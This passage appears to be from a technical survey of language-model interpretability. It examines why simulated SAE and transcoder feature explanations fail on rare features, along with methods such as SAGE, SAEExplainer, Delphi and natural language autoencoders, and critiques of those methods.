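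The paper is also inconsistent about the number of texts. The main text gives 10,000 for the transcoder and 1,000 for the SAE, but the figure's caption gives 10,000 for both. The appendix reports the same loss of 3.19 ± 0.09 for a set of 1,000. Losses on single tokens typically have a standard deviation about as large as their mean, so the standard error should be near 0.10 for 1,000 texts and 0.03 for 10,000. The reported uncertainty fits 1,000 texts better, unless it is a wider interval than one standard error.

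All the results come from one layer of one small model. Paulo and Belrose rewrote only one layer because they expected that rewriting all twelve would make the model useless. Testing a single layer makes the explanations look better suited to rewriting a whole network than they are, because errors from one rewritten layer never pass through another. It also limits how much good explanations could improve the result. The model is still near the 10–15% mark with the layer's output deleted, and the transcoder reaches only the 25% mark with true activations, so even perfect simulation could not have raised the model above 25%. A layer whose removal does more damage would show the effect of the explanations more clearly, but they did not test one.

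## Which features the explanations get wrong, and attempts to improve them

Sensitivity is the share of active features that a simulator marks as active, and specificity is the share of inactive features that it marks as inactive. Paulo and Belrose attribute the poor results on Pythia mainly to low specificity. Because nearly all features are inactive, wrongly marking even a small share of them as active produces many false activations.

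### The arithmetic of rare features

On each token, 32 of the transcoder's features are active and the other 32,736 are not. Suppose the simulator finds all 32 active ones. Its precision, the share of the features it marks as active that truly are, is then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{32}{32 + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times 32{,}736}$$

| Specificity | Inactive features marked as active | Precision |
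|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6,547 | 0.5% |
| 99% | 327 | 9% |
| 99.9% | 33 | 49% |
| 99.99% | 3 | 91% |

Paulo and Belrose measured a specificity of about 80%, which means that about 20% of inactive features were wrongly marked as active. At that rate, the decoder would add about 200 wrong columns for every right one. The rate would have to fall to 0.1% for even half of the marked features to be right.

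This is hard to see from detection scores. The detection test uses equal numbers of active and inactive snippets, so a simulator with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity would score 80%, which is close to the average for Pythia's transcoder features.

Quantile normalization removes most false positives but causes more misses. It fixes how many non-zero values each feature gets, so every remaining false positive takes the place of a true activation.

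One feature is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", but its explanation is just "the word 'stop'". Suppose that 40 of 10,000 texts end in "stop" and the feature is active on 10 of them. The explanation gives the simulator no basis for rating any of the 40 above the others. Without normalization, the simulator predicts that the feature is active on all 40, so it finds the 10 active texts but adds 30 false positives. With normalization, only 10 of the 40 texts keep a non-zero value, and on average the feature is active on 2.5 of those. False positives fall from 30 to 7.5, but sensitivity falls from 100% to 25%. Paulo and Belrose conclude that their pipeline is not specific enough without normalization and not sensitive enough with it.

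### Three tasks on Gemma 2 9B

In its companion study on Gemma 2 9B, EleutherAI tested separately how well a simulator finds active features, rejects inactive ones and predicts activation values. The study is undated but probably from around the end of 2024, because EleutherAI describes the 2024 explanation pipeline in it as its most recent work. The SAE reads the residual stream at layer 11 and has 131,000 features, of which about 50 are active on a token. Llama 3.1 8B predicted which features were active on the last token of each 32-token text.

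EleutherAI compared several kinds of explanation and simulator:

| Simulator and explanations | Sensitivity | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, explanations from the whole activation range | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| 8B, explanations from the strongest activations only | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| 8B, fine-tuned, explanations from the strongest activations only | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| 70B, explanations from the whole range | 0.44 | 0.27 |
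| 8B, explanations from the whole range with their fuzzing scores | 0.58 | 0.28 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity. Fine-tuning made the simulator better at identifying inactive features but worse at identifying active ones, partly because inactive examples greatly outnumbered active ones. In both the Gemma and Pythia experiments, explanations with higher scores had higher sensitivity and specificity, which may be why adding the fuzzing scores helped.

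The simulator mostly missed weakly active features, which matter less. EleutherAI ran Gemma with only some of the truly active features and measured the loss on 100 sequences of 64 tokens. Fewer than half of the features were enough to recover much of the loss if they were the most active ones, but most were needed if they were picked at random. Even when the simulator found more than half of the active features, missing a few of the strongest could change the model's predictions greatly, by more than 10 nats of KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

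The wrongly predicted features don't seem to have had decoder columns close to those of the truly active features. If they had, the wrong guesses would have done little harm. EleutherAI tested this by pairing predicted features with true ones to maximize the average similarity of their decoder columns. The similarity was no higher than one would expect from the correct guesses alone.

The simulator's specificity was about 90%, measured on 1,000 random inactive features per text. Consider a typical text with 50 active features, of which it finds 21. It also wrongly marks 100 of the 1,000 inactive ones, which gives

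$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 21}{2 \times 21 + 29 + 100} \approx 0.25$$

This is close to the reported 0.24, and precision is 21 out of 121, or 17%. But a full rewriting has to include all 131,000 features. The same 10% error rate would produce about 13,100 false positives, and precision would fall to about 0.2%. EleutherAI estimates that specificity would need to be between 99.9% and 99.99%. Even at 99.9%, there would be 131 false positives, compared with about 50 active features.

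A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem. When EleutherAI counted a feature as active only if the simulator gave it more than a 50% probability of being active, 9,000 features qualified, including 40% of the truly active ones. At a threshold of 99.9%, about 170 features qualified, and they included a truly active one only 1% of the time. The AUC, which is the chance that a random active feature is rated above a random inactive one, was 0.82. On average, therefore, $0.18 \times 131{,}000 \approx 23{,}600$ inactive features are rated above an active one, too many for any threshold to pick out the 50 active features.

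For the third task, EleutherAI gave the simulator only active features and asked how strongly each was active. Its predictions had a correlation of between 0.16 and 0.21 with the true values, which accounts for 3–4% of the variance. Even when the simulator is right that a feature is active, it can therefore predict little about how strong the activation is. Explanations generated from the strongest activations did best on this task, although they were worse for finding active features.

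### Faults in the explanations themselves

These figures measure how often predictions fail but not what is wrong with the explanations. Parkhamchuk and Payne examined 50 features of a Gemma 2 2B SAE by hand and rejected 19 of the explanations generated by Delphi, the current version of EleutherAI's pipeline. Seven were too broad or too narrow, two were false, and three were unclear or too long. One of the false explanations said a feature detected short substrings, when it was active on tokens ending in "u".

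The other seven described the text before a token, although the feature was better explained by its effect on the next token. For example, one feature predicts a word related to applications. The pipeline is bound to miss such effects because the explaining model receives only texts and activations, not which next tokens the feature makes more likely.

Parkhamchuk and Payne also found that a feature's strongest activations often follow a clear pattern, while the weaker ones, which make up more than 98% of the total, are much noisier. This may partly explain why the simulator for Gemma had trouble with weak activations.

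### Making broad explanations narrower

Paulo and Belrose suggest showing the explaining model contrasting pairs of very similar features, so that it has to describe how they differ. EleutherAI has built a related method into Delphi that contrasts texts instead of features. According to its documentation, Delphi compares embeddings of text snippets to find "hard negatives", which resemble the snippets that activate a feature but don't activate it themselves. Its contrastive explainer puts activating snippets and hard negatives into one prompt. For the "stop" feature, a hard negative might be a snippet about a bus stop, which would show that the word alone is not enough to activate the feature. The documentation gives no figures on how much this improves explanations.

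*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has a language model test its own explanations. GPT-5 reads ten snippets on which a feature is strongly active, proposes four explanations and writes a test sentence for each. SAGE runs the sentences through the model under study and measures the feature's activation. GPT-5 then accepts, rejects or revises each explanation, or tries another sentence. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, listed one feature as representing negative contractions with "n't". Sentences with "won't" and "don't" produced no activation, so SAGE narrowed the explanation to the ending of "can't".

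Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia on ten features from each of four layers in three models. They measured generative accuracy by having a language model write sentences from an explanation and counting those that strongly activated the feature. Averaged over the twelve layers, it rose from 0.30 with Neuronpedia to 0.59 with SAGE. Predictive accuracy, which is the correlation between simulated and true activations on new snippets, rose only from 0.64 to 0.71. The larger gain in generative accuracy makes sense, because an explanation that names a single reliable trigger would get a perfect score. Narrowing an explanation to exclude text that doesn't activate the feature raises this measure, even if the explanation also leaves out much of the text that does.

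*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses such tests to train the explaining model. The explainer receives a feature's decoder column directly and first learns to imitate Neuronpedia's explanations. It then writes several candidate explanations for each feature, and another model writes texts based on each one. The explanation whose texts activate the feature most strongly becomes the preferred answer, and a plausible but clearly weaker one becomes the negative example. Two rounds of training make the explainer more likely to produce the preferred answers. For one feature, the explanation changed from "HTML tags and their attributes" to a description of the tags for superscript, and generative accuracy rose from 0 to 1.

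In two layers of Gemma 2 9B, SAEExplainer reached generative accuracies of 46% and 55%, compared with 21% and 28% for Neuronpedia's default explanations. Much of this gain may not require the new training method, since explanations by Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Neuronpedia scored 40% and 49%. He and colleagues also measured how often features with very different vectors had similar explanations. The rate was 15.92% for Neuronpedia's default explanations and 3.74% for SAEExplainer's. This matters for simulation because a simulator can't distinguish two features with the same description.

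However, their reward depends on the highest activation that any of the generated texts reaches, so an explanation can score well by listing many specific terms even if only one of them activates the feature strongly. One of their example explanations names a programming language, a library, a file, a class and two programming concepts for a single feature.

Neither group reports the loss of a model patched with activations simulated from the new explanations, and neither does Delphi's documentation, so it is unknown whether any of these methods would beat the zero baseline on Pythia. They would have to reduce false positives by a factor of about 200 for even half of the marked features to be right, and doubling generative accuracy falls far short of that.

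More careful explanations can make prediction worse. Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent with tools much like SAGE's, and also asked human interpretability researchers to investigate the same features. On 27 features, detection scores averaged 85% for Delphi's one-shot explanations, 81% for the agent's and 58% for the humans'. For one feature, Delphi's explanation was simply "so far", which scored 97.5%. The human explanation also covered "thus far" and "to date" and specified which word in each phrase activates the feature, but it scored 59%. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the added qualifications made the scoring model, Claude Haiku 4.5, less accurate. They also take the results as weak evidence that the features themselves limit the scores, because many can't be described cleanly in one sentence.

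### Describing activations instead of features

One way around the limits of a single sentence per feature is to write a new description for every activation. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published a method for this in May 2026. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation vector $h$ in place of a word and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only this description and produces a vector $\hat h$. Training pushes $\hat h$ as close as possible to $h$, and the measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

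$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 is no better than always predicting the average, and 1 is perfect. The two copies first learn from summaries that Claude wrote of the preceding text, which gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) doesn't judge thousands of features separately, so it avoids the problem of false positives adding up across them. But it doesn't replace an encoder in the way Paulo and Belrose attempted. Their simulator had only the explanations and the text, whereas the NLA's verbalizer needs the true activation from the original model. The verbalizer is itself an encoder, and as a full language model it is much harder to understand than a transcoder's single matrix. Each description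 it writes applies to only one activation, so readers get no rule for predicting the activation on a new text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues patched reconstructed activations into a model to change its behaviour rather than to measure its loss. While Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, the NLA's description of an activation suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They edited the description to refer to a mouse. Replacing the activation with the vector reconstructed from the edited text had no effect. Adding the difference between the edited and original reconstructions changed the rhyme, but only about half the time.

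The descriptions also contain many false claims about the input. For example, one description of a text about Korean historical records included a specific source that the text did not mention. Claims about a text's general theme were more often right than claims about names or details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more reliable. The rate of false claims stayed about the same during training, even though deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one.

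In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the false claims by having a language model reward true statements and penalize false ones. This worked when they added it briefly at the end of training, but using it throughout made the descriptions vague and hedged. SAGE and SAEExplainer are meant to remove the same fault from feature explanations.

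Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to the training target itself. They argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify an activation, and that the description can still be wrong about what the activation does. In their example, a description lists words typical of the activation, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and then interprets the activation as the model's decision to deliver bad news gently. The typical words alone may be enough for the reconstruction. Replacing the interpretation with a false one would change the score only to the extent that the new wording moved the reconstructed vector.

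Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that the content of the descriptions matters. When a prompt rewarded Opus 4.6 for even numbers, they edited the description to say that even numbers carried a penalty. Adding the resulting difference vector made the model give odd numbers more often. Šekrst and Geld accept that this shows a causal link between the activation and the model's choice, but they reply that it doesn't establish whether the activation is a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency toward certain outputs, since the edit could have the same effect in each case.

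A description that repeats the input can also be enough to reconstruct an activation fairly well. *Cycle consistent activation oracles* reports that a similar method mostly produced guesses about the surrounding text instead of good descriptions of the activation. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on just the last 12 tokens of the input, with no description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. An NLA that read activations from 12 positions reached about 0.8. Its descriptions quoted 11.2 consecutive tokens of the input on average, compared with 2.8 for their standard NLA, which reads one position.

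An FVE in the range Anthropic reports is therefore weak evidence that a description contains anything beyond what the model has just read. The comparison is rough, though, because Bazzani and Mossing studied a different model, Qwen3-8B. They do not consider the copying a major problem for now, since the NLA with 12 positions did about as well as the others on most of their evaluations. Another of their experiments suggests that the descriptions contain more than quotations. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess an author's age group or native language, or the period in which a book was written. With almost every wording of the question, it guessed better from the standard NLA's descriptions than from the text itself.
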